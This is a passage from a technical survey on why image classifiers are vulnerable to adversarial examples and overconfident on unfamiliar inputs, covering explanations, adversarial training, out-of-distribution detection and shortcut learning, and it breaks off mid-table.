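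Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with random weights. If the depth is fixed and no layer is extremely narrow compared with the others, the network is almost linear in a fairly large ball around any given input. A linear function with random weights usually has a small value compared with its slope, so a short step along the slope reverses its sign. The length of this step is at most a constant times the input's length divided by √D. Very deep random networks instead compute an almost constant function, which rules out adversarial examples of this kind. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay linear enough for the same reasoning to apply.

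Linearity alone cannot explain why boundaries lie close to correctly classified examples, because a linear function can also have a wide margin. Bartlett and colleagues mention two earlier methods for training robust networks, one meant to remove local linearity and one that kept it. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter as well as more distant. The distance to the boundary depends on how steep the score is compared with its value at the image, and the linear account does not explain why training produces such steep scores.

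### Boundaries tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that the boundary crosses the data manifold at a shallow angle, so that it stays close to the data in directions where natural images hardly vary. Suppose, for example, that one class lies at x_1 = 1 and the other at x_1 = −1, and that x_2 is always zero. The boundary x_1 = 0 has a margin of 1. The boundary x_1 + 10·x_2 = 0 gives every training and test example the same label as the first boundary does, but its margin is only 1/√101, or about 0.1.

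When there are many unused directions, the boundary can come close to the examples without tilting much along any one of them. If there are 3,000 unused directions and each has a weight of 0.5, the margin falls to 1/√751, or about 0.04.

Bortolussi and Sanguinetti argue that training leaves the weights in such directions essentially random, so some tilt is almost certain. Their argument is informal and depends on how training starts. If a linear model starts with all weights at zero, its weights in unused directions stay at zero. Random starting weights could leave a tilt, and so could slight variations in the training images that happen to help predict the labels.

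In 2021, Shamir and colleagues suggested a "dimpled manifold" account, in which the boundary runs close alongside the data manifold and bends gently to one side or the other so that each example falls in the right class.

Both accounts predict that the smallest changes that alter a classifier's label point away from the data manifold. The curvature measurements described earlier fit this prediction, because these changes lie largely in directions in which natural images differ little from one another. But Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Stutz and colleagues that found adversarial examples on the manifold as well, so a boundary lying just outside the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples.

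### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that natural images contain faint patterns that predict the class, although people don't notice them. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalise it for using these patterns. In their account, a small alteration can replace the patterns a classifier uses to recognise one class with those of another.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used a relabelled training set. The researchers altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network gave it a different class, which became its label. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", so to a person almost every label looks wrong. A new network trained only on this set nevertheless labelled unaltered test images correctly far more often than chance. It could have learned this only from the small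 alterations, so they must contain information that also holds for natural images.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, had reached a similar conclusion by studying the geometry of decision boundaries. They found the directions in which a CIFAR-10 network's boundaries curved most, on average over many images, then moved images along these directions and recorded the class scores. Adding or subtracting one pattern of "stray gashes", as they call them, changed the network's classification from bird to frog. The score followed much the same curve whatever the starting image, so the network added up evidence from such patterns mostly regardless of context. Jetley and colleagues conclude that a network is most vulnerable in the same directions that it uses to classify. If they are right, a defence that suppresses the network's response in these directions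 must also reduce accuracy.

Salvatore and colleagues object that such features do not explain what happens when a network becomes robust. The whole set of inputs that the network confidently assigns to a class then loses dimensions, which is a broader change than ignoring some features would be. The next section covers their own explanation, which starts from the dimension of that set.

### Too few examples

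A classifier may need more examples to learn a wide margin than to learn correct labels. Ford and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Schmidt and colleagues in which networks became robust on their training images but much less so on test images. Ford and colleagues found the same gap when they trained networks with noise.

Training on more ordinary images doesn't seem to be enough to make a network robust, however. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and Sutton and colleagues could still change the label a ResNet-50 gave to 94% of the validation images. The comparison is loose, since ImageNet also has more classes and larger images. The shortage of examples better explains why adversarial training is difficult than why ordinary networks are vulnerable.

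### Features that share directions

The newest explanations concern the inside of the network. Many researchers think that a layer represents features of its input, such as "has fur", as directions in the space of its outputs. A layer with m outputs has room for only m perpendicular directions. A network can represent more features than that if their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. Let a_i be the strength of feature i and v_i its direction, with length 1. The layer's output h is the sum of all a_i·v_i, and reading off feature j gives

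v_j·h = a_j + the sum over all other features i of a_i · (v_j·v_i)

Interference between overlapping features stays small on natural images because only a few features are active at once. Suppose that feature j overlaps with 50 others, with an inner product of 0.1 each. A photograph that activates two of those 50 at strength 1 shifts the reading of feature j by 0.2. An altered image that activates all 50 at a strength of only 0.2 shifts it by 1, as much as feature j itself would at strength 1.

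Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with an artificial task. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total, so the true class is known even after an alteration. A middle layer with fewer outputs than classes forced the class directions to overlap. With 30 classes and 10 outputs, the alterations found by a search had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to those predicted from the overlaps, compared with 0 for random directions. When the layer had as many outputs as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

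The theory also predicts when an alteration that fools one network will fool another. When the classes in the training data occurred together in a fixed pattern, separately trained networks arranged their directions almost identically, and 98% of the alterations that fooled one network also fooled another. When the classes occurred independently, the arrangements differed and the figure was 5%.

The evidence from images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and limited the layer before the class scores to between two and ten outputs. They compared each alteration's effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 for the network with two outputs, which was 58.7% accurate, but 0.16 for the one with ten, which was 89.3% accurate. The overlaps explain least about the network most like an ordinary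 one, and alterations still succeeded there. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 because it made them use fewer dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that these measurements concern only the class directions at the end of the network, so overlaps between features in earlier layers could still be important.

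Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units and varied how often each feature occurred. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where pairs of features shared a direction with opposite signs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

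Gorton and Lewis could only estimate superposition indirectly for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a few active features, and these rebuilt the outputs of robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign that robust networks have less superposition. The outputs might be easier to rebuild for another reason, although Gorton and Lewis could not think of one.

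### Predictions that separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true together. Linearity describes how small changes add up, while the accounts of tilted boundaries and faint features concern which directions matter. Some of the best-known findings also fit more than one explanation. Alterations should transfer between networks if the networks have learned the same faint features or have arranged their features in the same way. Gorton and Lewis offer another interpretation of the relabelled training set, in which the alterations are interfering mixtures of features that are useful on natural images.

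The artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues separates two of the accounts. Every input number in the task is legitimate evidence, so the data contain no hidden features of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues describe. Adversarial examples still appear once directions have to overlap, so hidden features are not necessary for them. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient. To test whether it is also necessary, researchers would have to remove the overlaps from a network trained on photographs and leave the hidden features in the data. If the network were still vulnerable, superposition would not be necessary. Gorton and Lewis know of no method for controlling superposition in real networks, so this test cannot yet be run.

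A network that resists small changes to its training images but not to new images probably needs more training data. If small changes to its training images also cause errors, something other than a shortage of data must be responsible, perhaps the network's size or a conflict between robustness and the features it relies on.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training asks only that each training image lie in the right region. Adversarial training asks the same of every image within a fixed distance of it. The procedure looks for weights θ that make

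average over training examples (x, y) of [largest value of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all permitted changes δ]

as small as possible. Here ℓ is the loss and f_θ is the network. With the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 steps out of 255, each number can take 17 values, so the box around a typical image contains about 10^3,780 images, and all of them should be in the same region as the original. No procedure can check them all. At each training step, a search finds a bad change within the box, and the network learns from the altered image with its original label. This pushes the boundary outwards where it is closest, but it does not guarantee that the whole box ends up on the right side.

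*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual version of the search makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. Adversarial training also needs far more data. The paper's best CIFAR-10 network trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as in the original training set.

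Robustness to one kind of change does not extend to every other kind. In Ford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. On the most severe change of contrast, the adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for an ordinary network.

Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary networks. The last column of the table uses only cases where the accuracy of exactly the same design with ordinary training was available.

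| Dataset and largest permitted change | Robust networks | Mean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean difference from the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per number | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per number | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per number | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

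Adversarial training does not account for all of the differences, because the networks often had different training data and settings. Extra synthetic images, for instance, may make the loss of accuracy look smaller. A hybrid system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the highest among the 98 networks in the first row.

The explanations account for this trade-off in different ways. If faint patterns help to predict the class, a robust network has to stop using some of them. If superposition lets a network represent more features, reducing superposition means it can represent fewer. A network may also be too small to form regions that contain all the boxes.

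### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is always an upper estimate, because a better search might find more errors. Ford and colleagues describe several published defences that seemed to work only because they flattened the gradients that guide the usual searches, so the searches missed errors that were still there. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have raised suspicion. Researchers now mostly report results under AutoAttack, a standard set of four search methods.

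In Bunzel's comparison of July 2026, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.3%, measured with AutoAttack and the limit of 8/255. That network was 93.6% accurate on unaltered images, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5%. The robust networks in the comparison date from 2018 to 2024, and progress was slow towards the end of that period. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record from 71.1% to about 74%.

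To see how far larger networks and more data could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/n^β + E

where N is the number of weights, n is the number of images, and the other letters are constants that the fit determines. B and E also depend on how realistic the images are. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Even for perfectly realistic images, the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. This is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude, and it assumes that training methods and network designs stay much the same.

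People may not reach 100% on this test either. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people altered images that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy is also about 90%. People fell short mainly because some alterations had changed what the picture showed. One image of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them. Such an image is not an adversarial example by the usual definition, but the benchmark still counts the network's answer as an error. The estimates imply that people rejected the original label for more than a third of the images that fooled the network.

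The human figure comes from a small study. It also depends on the assumption that people would correctly label all the altered images that the network got right, since they judged only the ones it got wrong. The comparison also favours people, because the search was for changes that would mislead the network, not a person. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues in which small changes to high-resolution ImageNet photographs fooled people too, and did so more often when the search had used a robust network.

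## Inputs far from the training data

There are 10^7,398 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10. The boxes used in adversarial training around the 50,000 training images contain at most about 10^3,785 of them, and ordinary training constrains the labels of far fewer. The network still labels all the others, often with high confidence.

### Labels for random pixels

Somepalli and colleagues mapped planes through images of random static and found large, uniform regions. DenseNet, a convolutional network with many skip connections, labelled all of these images "bird", while the vision transformer labelled them "frog" or "automobile". Planes through photographs with shuffled pixels looked similar.

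They explain this with a lemma about smooth networks. Let f(x) be a network output between 0 and 1, such as the confidence in one class, for inputs with n dimensions. Suppose that for all inputs x and y

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) · ‖x − y‖

so that L limits how steeply the output can change. Let m be the median of f over the whole cube. For an image of random pixels, f(x) then lies within t of m with a probability of at least

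1 − L·e^(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n)

The proof starts from the half of the cube where f is at most m. In many dimensions, nearly every point of a cube lies close to any set that fills half of it. Any point within t√n/L of the starting half has an output of at most m + t, because the condition limits how fast the output can rise. The same argument, starting from the half where f is at least m, gives the lower limit.

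The guarantee weakens quickly as L grows. With 3,072 dimensions and t = 0.1, the chance of a larger deviation is at most about 10^−85 if L is 1, and about 8% if L is 10. If L is 100, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

Somepalli and colleagues call the uniform regions inevitable for smooth networks, but ordinary networks are probably too steep for the lemma to predict them. Paiton and colleagues found that a change of length 0.25 altered the label of nearly every CIFAR-10 image. If the network was 95% confident in the original label, its confidence in that label must have fallen to 50% or less over this distance. The slope is then at least 1.8, which makes L at least 100. The lemma uses the steepest slope anywhere in the cube, but the network may be much less steep around static than around photographs, which would explain the maps.

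### Confidence along a ray

The lemma also leaves open whether the nearly constant confidence is high or low. For ReLU networks, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence in some class tends to 1 along almost every ray from the origin. The argument uses the cells described earlier:

1. Multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that αx moves outwards along a ray. The network has finitely many cells and each is convex, so the ray cannot leave a cell and come back to it. Beyond some distance it stays in one cell for ever.
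2. In that cell, the score of class c is α(T_c·x) + t_c.
3. Let k be the class with the largest T_c·x. Its lead over any other class j is α(T_k − T_j)·x + (t_k − t_j), which grows without limit.
4. The confidence in class k is 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes, so it tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same weights T in any cell. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for trained networks.

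The XOR network shows both the rule and the exception. Let class 1 have the score f − 0.5 and class 0 the score 0, which leaves the labels unchanged. At the training point (1, 1), the network's confidence in class 0 is 62%. At (10, 10), far from all four training points, f is −18 and the confidence exceeds 99.999999%. At (−10, −10), both hidden units are off, so the two classes have the same weights, all zero, and the confidence stays at 62% however far the point moves in that direction.

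The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values cannot exceed 1 and so an image cannot move outwards for ever. Hein and colleagues measured how far out the effect begins by multiplying noise images by a growing factor until a trained network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. When they then reduced all values above 1 to 1, the network was still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the resulting images on each of four datasets. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values become exactly 1, so the image is mostly white with coloured specks.

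### Meaningless images with confident labels

A search inside the cube can also find meaningless images that a network labels with high confidence. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an evolutionary algorithm that stores, for each class, the image that has received the highest confidence so far. At each step, the algorithm copies a stored image, changes the copy at random and runs the network on it. If the copy receives higher confidence for some class than that class's stored image did, it replaces that image.

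One version of the search changed pixel values directly and produced static. The other changed a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, and produced patterns with symmetry and repetition.

Both versions soon produced images that people could not recognise but that an MNIST network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence in the static images was 21.6%, though its confidence exceeded 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. With regular patterns, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations.

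Many of the patterns contained some features of the class. The "baseball" image had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Removing some copies of a repeated element usually lowered the confidence slightly. A classifier only has to learn what distinguishes baseballs from the other 999 classes. Red stitching on white does this well among photographs, so the classifier can do well in training without detecting the rest of the ball.

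Other networks gave some of these images the same label. A second network of the same design, trained from different starting weights, did so for about 64% of the ImageNet patterns. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the figure was 17 to 21%.

### The size of the confident regions

Individual images show that such inputs exist, but not how much of the space they occupy. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure this through a class's perceptual manifold, the set of inputs with confidence above a threshold p₀:

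PM = {x in [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > p₀}

They set the confidence threshold p₀ to 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. To draw a sample, they start from an image of random pixels and repeatedly move it in the direction that most increases the logarithm of the confidence, clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. The search stops once the confidence passes p₀.

They then compute how the samples vary. The covariance matrix of the samples has D eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_D, which are the variances along D perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

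d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If three directions have equal variance and the others have none, d is 3. If one of the three has a variance of 1 and the other two have 0.1 each, d is only 1.4. The ratio therefore counts directions but gives little weight to those with little variance.

| Network | Dimensions of the input space | Participation ratio, network's samples | Participation ratio, natural images |
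|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10–11 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The figures for natural images are for a single class or type of scene. Nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension show the same contrast, with at least 500 for the WideResNet's samples and about 20 for natural images.

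CLIP learns to match images with descriptions instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. It turns both into lists of numbers and compares them by cosine similarity. Salvatore and colleagues therefore replaced the confidence threshold with a similarity threshold of 0.6. The samples for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise and had about the same dimension as those for the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", which also looked like noise.

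The threshold of 0.6 is an odd choice for comparing CLIP with people. Natural images typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a simple description such as "an image of a cat", so the set meant to represent CLIP's concept of a cat excludes ordinary cat photographs. Still, the experiment shows that static can match a description far better than a typical photograph does.

### From dimension to distance

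Salvatore and colleagues propose that these high dimensions cause adversarial examples. If the "cat" set nearly fills the space, every photograph of a dog must lie close to it. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the lengths of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. In a simulation with semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance was about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension, almost the same as between two random points, and about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives only 11 in the full-dimensional case, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

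A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is four times the length of the largest change that the usual CIFAR-10 limit permits and 28 times the 0.25 that was enough for the ordinary ResNet-50. The model therefore predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. It also depends on the ellipsoid being large. If R is close to zero, the formula gives D/6 whatever the dimension, so a tiny set with 3,072 dimensions is as far away as a single point.

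A comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers with different robust accuracies provides evidence from real networks. The more robust classifiers had perceptual manifolds with lower participation ratios, and the search had to move further from random noise to reach them. The average squared distance rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. A smaller comparison on ImageNet gave similar results.

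The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for natural images. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, however, a few classes had much lower values, including deer (80), dogs (133) and horses (140), and some of their samples were recognisable. The search started from static and used only the network's confidence as a guide, so the recognisable samples are good evidence that the network had learned something closer to the human categories.

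### Why the dimensions are hard to interpret

Strictly speaking, the perceptual manifold has 3,072 dimensions for every one of these networks, including the most robust. Confidence changes continuously with the input, so if a network is 95% confident about an image, it is more than 90% confident about every image in some small ball around it, and that ball has all 3,072 dimensions. The figures of 3,060 and 250 are effective dimensions of the samples that one search produced.

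The same reasoning applies to people. Someone who sees a cat in a photograph will still see one if every pixel value changes slightly and independently, so the set of all inputs that people would call cats also has 3,072 dimensions. The figure of 10 describes the photographs in a dataset, while the figure of 3,060 describes images found by a search that began in noise.

For the ordinary networks, the starting noise accounts for almost the whole result. Random pixels vary equally in all directions, so their true participation ratio is D. With N samples, the measured value is about D/(1 + D/N), which is about 3,063 for a million CIFAR-sized noise images and about 131,000 for a million ImageNet-sized ones. The values for the WideResNet and the ResNet-50 are close to these. They would be if the search stopped after a barely noticeable change to the noise, and the short distances suggest that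 it did.

In a robust network, the search has to go further, and it builds up similar patterns in every sample, so the samples vary in fewer ways. Low dimension, long distance and high robust accuracy could all follow from the network's confidence changing slowly with the input, which adversarial training directly encourages around the training images. The low dimension would then be a by-product of robustness, not its cause. Training networks to have a lower dimension and checking whether they become more robust could test this, but none of the 18 networks was trained that way.

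An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite trend. It shares two of the 2026 paper's three authors and measured the same kind of set with random slices. In three dimensions, a random line usually misses another line but hits a plane. In general, flat pieces of dimensions a and b in a D-dimensional space usually meet only if a + b is at least D. The researchers therefore searched for a confident image within random slices of increasing dimension, each passing through a training image of another class. If d* was the lowest dimension at which they reliably found one, they estimated the set's dimension as D − d*.

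All ten CIFAR-10 classes had more than 3,000 dimensions by this measure, and networks whose classes had higher dimensions performed better. The dimension rose with the width of the network and the size of the training set, and it was lower for networks trained on random labels. Among many WideResNets, those with higher dimensions lost less accuracy to random noise and other corruptions. The exception was averaging the confidences of several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

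Fort and colleagues tested resistance to random corruptions, whereas Salvatore and colleagues tested resistance to worst-case changes, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Still, anyone who claims that excess dimension makes networks fragile ought to explain why it was associated with greater robustness in the 2022 study.

### Refusing to answer

A classifier that labels static "bird" needs a way to reject such inputs. The usual approach is to add a detector that gives each input a score S(x) and accepts the input if the score is at least a threshold λ. The simplest detector uses the highest confidence the network assigns to any class as the score.

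Researchers judge detectors in two main ways. One is to set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar images it wrongly accepts. The other, called AUROC, is to pair familiar images with unfamiliar ones and measure how often the familiar image has the higher score. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

The confidence threshold controls how many familiar images the classifier refuses, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will refuse unfamiliar ones. Hein and colleagues point out that refusing inputs below a threshold cannot catch those far along a ray, where confidence approaches 1. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only increases the distance at which confidence gets that high.

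Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested detectors of this kind on 14 ImageNet networks. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors wrongly accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The researchers argue that low confidence means doubt about which known class is right, not about whether any of them is. An ImageNet photograph of several objects may have low confidence even though it is familiar. A classifier for cats and dogs may be confident that an aeroplane is a dog because the aeroplane has a feature that separates dogs from cats.

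Text classifiers have the same problem. A language model that classified whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on its own dataset. But at the same kind of threshold, its detectors accepted at least 92% of the examples from two other datasets.

More accurate networks are not reliably better at refusing unfamiliar inputs. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors of unfamiliar images on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different procedures. The eight test sets ranged from objects similar to ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and artificial images. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard network, then levelled off or declined slightly. Some procedures that raise accuracy also narrow the range of the highest scores, so the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap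 more. No detector was best for every training procedure.

### An "other" class

Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent these errors by adding a class for their meaningless images and retraining the network. This failed on MNIST. They repeated the process for 15 rounds, adding new images each time, but the search still found meaningless images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

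Retraining an ImageNet network with 9,000 meaningless images as a 1,001st class lowered the median confidence that the search could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the network had partly learned to recognise how the images were made. It also put into the new class 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had made earlier with the same pattern generator.

The extra class does not guarantee that a network will reject inputs unlike that class's training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

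With CLIP, one can describe the "other" class in words. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) does this with texts about things outside the known classes. The table shows how many unfamiliar images its method wrongly accepted at the 95% threshold.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1% |
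| ImageNet | Textures | 18.2% |
| ImageNet | NINCO (objects similar to ImageNet classes) | 60.9% |

The method rejects handwritten digits almost perfectly, but it still accepts most of the unfamiliar objects in NINCO.

### Training on outliers

Instead of adding a class, engineers can train the network to be unsure about inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues made half of each training batch noise and trained the network to give every class equal confidence on it. In a second version, they first searched for changes to each noise image that raised the network's confidence, altering each pixel value by at most 0.3, and then trained the network on the altered image. The table gives the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks in the top-scoring class.

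| Images | Ordinary training | Noise | Altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered by a new search | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

With ten classes, confidence in the top label cannot fall below 10%. Training on plain noise lowered the network's confidence on noise, but a search still found nearby inputs that it labelled confidently. Training on altered noise largely eliminated these confident labels without reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10. Neither kind of training helped with CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training photographs. The ray theorem still applies. Training on altered noise raised the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, but did not prevent the network from reaching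 it.

Training on real photographs as outliers has a different drawback. It teaches the network to be unsure about unusual images, including unusual images of the familiar classes, which a useful classifier should still recognise. Li and colleagues found that this training improved the detection of most kinds of unfamiliar images, though not of MNIST digits, but reduced accuracy on altered images of the familiar classes by more than 10%.

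### Confidence that depends on distance

A guarantee far from the data requires a different formula for confidence. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine an ordinary network with two density estimates. Let q(x) be the estimated density of familiar images at x, r(x) that of outliers, and M the number of classes. The new confidence in class y is

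p(y | x) = [q(x)·p_net(y | x) + r(x)/M] / [q(x) + r(x)]

where p_net is the network's own confidence. If q is much larger than r, the result is close to p_net, and if r is much larger, it is close to 1/M. With ten classes and a network that is 100% confident, the result is 99.1% when q is 100 times r, and 10.9% when r is 100 times q. The label does not change.

Each density is a sum of bell curves, and the curves for outliers are wider than those for familiar images. Wider curves fade more slowly, so r must eventually dominate. Meinke and Hein prove that the confidence in every class therefore tends to 1/M as the distance to the nearest training image grows, even for a ReLU network. They also derive an upper limit on the confidence anywhere in a ball of inputs. When they searched such balls around noise images, every other method they tested gave a confident answer on at least one dataset.

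The guarantee covers only inputs that are far from the training data by a rescaled pixel distance. A photograph of an animal missing from the training set can be close to training photographs by that measure, and the proof then sets no useful limit on the classifier's confidence.

Measuring distance between a network's features instead of pixels doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training hadn't required it to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and a detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of only 0.54. Larger networks learn more varied features, but the variety grows slowly with size. Even for a very large vision transformer with extensive pretraining, a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. Krumpl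 and colleagues found, however, that distance-based detectors varied less between training procedures than those based on the network's output.

Better estimates of the density of familiar inputs don't always help either. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The density of the familiar inputs is the same at −2 and +2, although unfamiliar inputs are far more likely at +2. A detector using this exact density has an AUROC of 0.86. One that rates higher numbers as more likely to be unfamiliar reaches 0.92, the best possible. The best detector depends on the ratio of the two densities, so it requires knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs as well. In autonomous driving, one of Li and colleagues' examples, the unfamiliar inputs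 are different each time.

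## Regions that follow the wrong property

Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can learn to recognise them partly by the grass. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) cites a network that failed to recognise cows on a beach for this reason. Such photographs are unaltered, and people recognise the animal at once. The network gets them wrong because it separated the training classes by a property that accompanies most cows but does not make an animal a cow. Researchers call such a property a shortcut or a spurious feature, and dependence on it shortcut learning.

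### Agreement on the source, disagreement outside it

An ordinary test set rarely exposes a shortcut, because its images come from the same source as the training set. Suppose that 95% of the cows in a collection stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A network that classifies images only by the ground is then 95% accurate. In a collection with the proportions reversed, the same network would be 5% accurate. Its regions are the same in both cases, and so are the inputs it gets wrong, cows on sand and camels on grass, but these now make up 95% of the images instead of 5%.

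The coloured-digit task, a variant of MNIST, reproduces this in an experiment. The network has to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and every digit is red or green. Colour indicates the right class for 80% of the digits in one training source and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test source. Some labels are deliberately wrong, so shape alone can give at most 75% accuracy in any source. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that a network with ordinary training was 87.4% accurate on the training sources and 17.1% on the test source. Colour alone would give about 85% and 10%, so the network must have relied mostly on colour. A network that received the digits in grey was about 73% accurate on both the training and test sources.

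### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to four convolutional networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

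Texture is a useful shortcut on ImageNet. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right class among its top five for 70.0% of the images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training images in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time, so the network's design did not prevent it from learning shape.

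Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the mixed images favoured texture, because it covered the background as well as the object and brought some colour and local outlines with it. They also object that people answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes. They instead weakened one property at a time in ordinary photographs. They cut each image into a grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape, smoothed the image to reduce texture, or removed its colour. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered images.

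| | Shape, 3 × 3 grid | Shape, 6 × 6 grid | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
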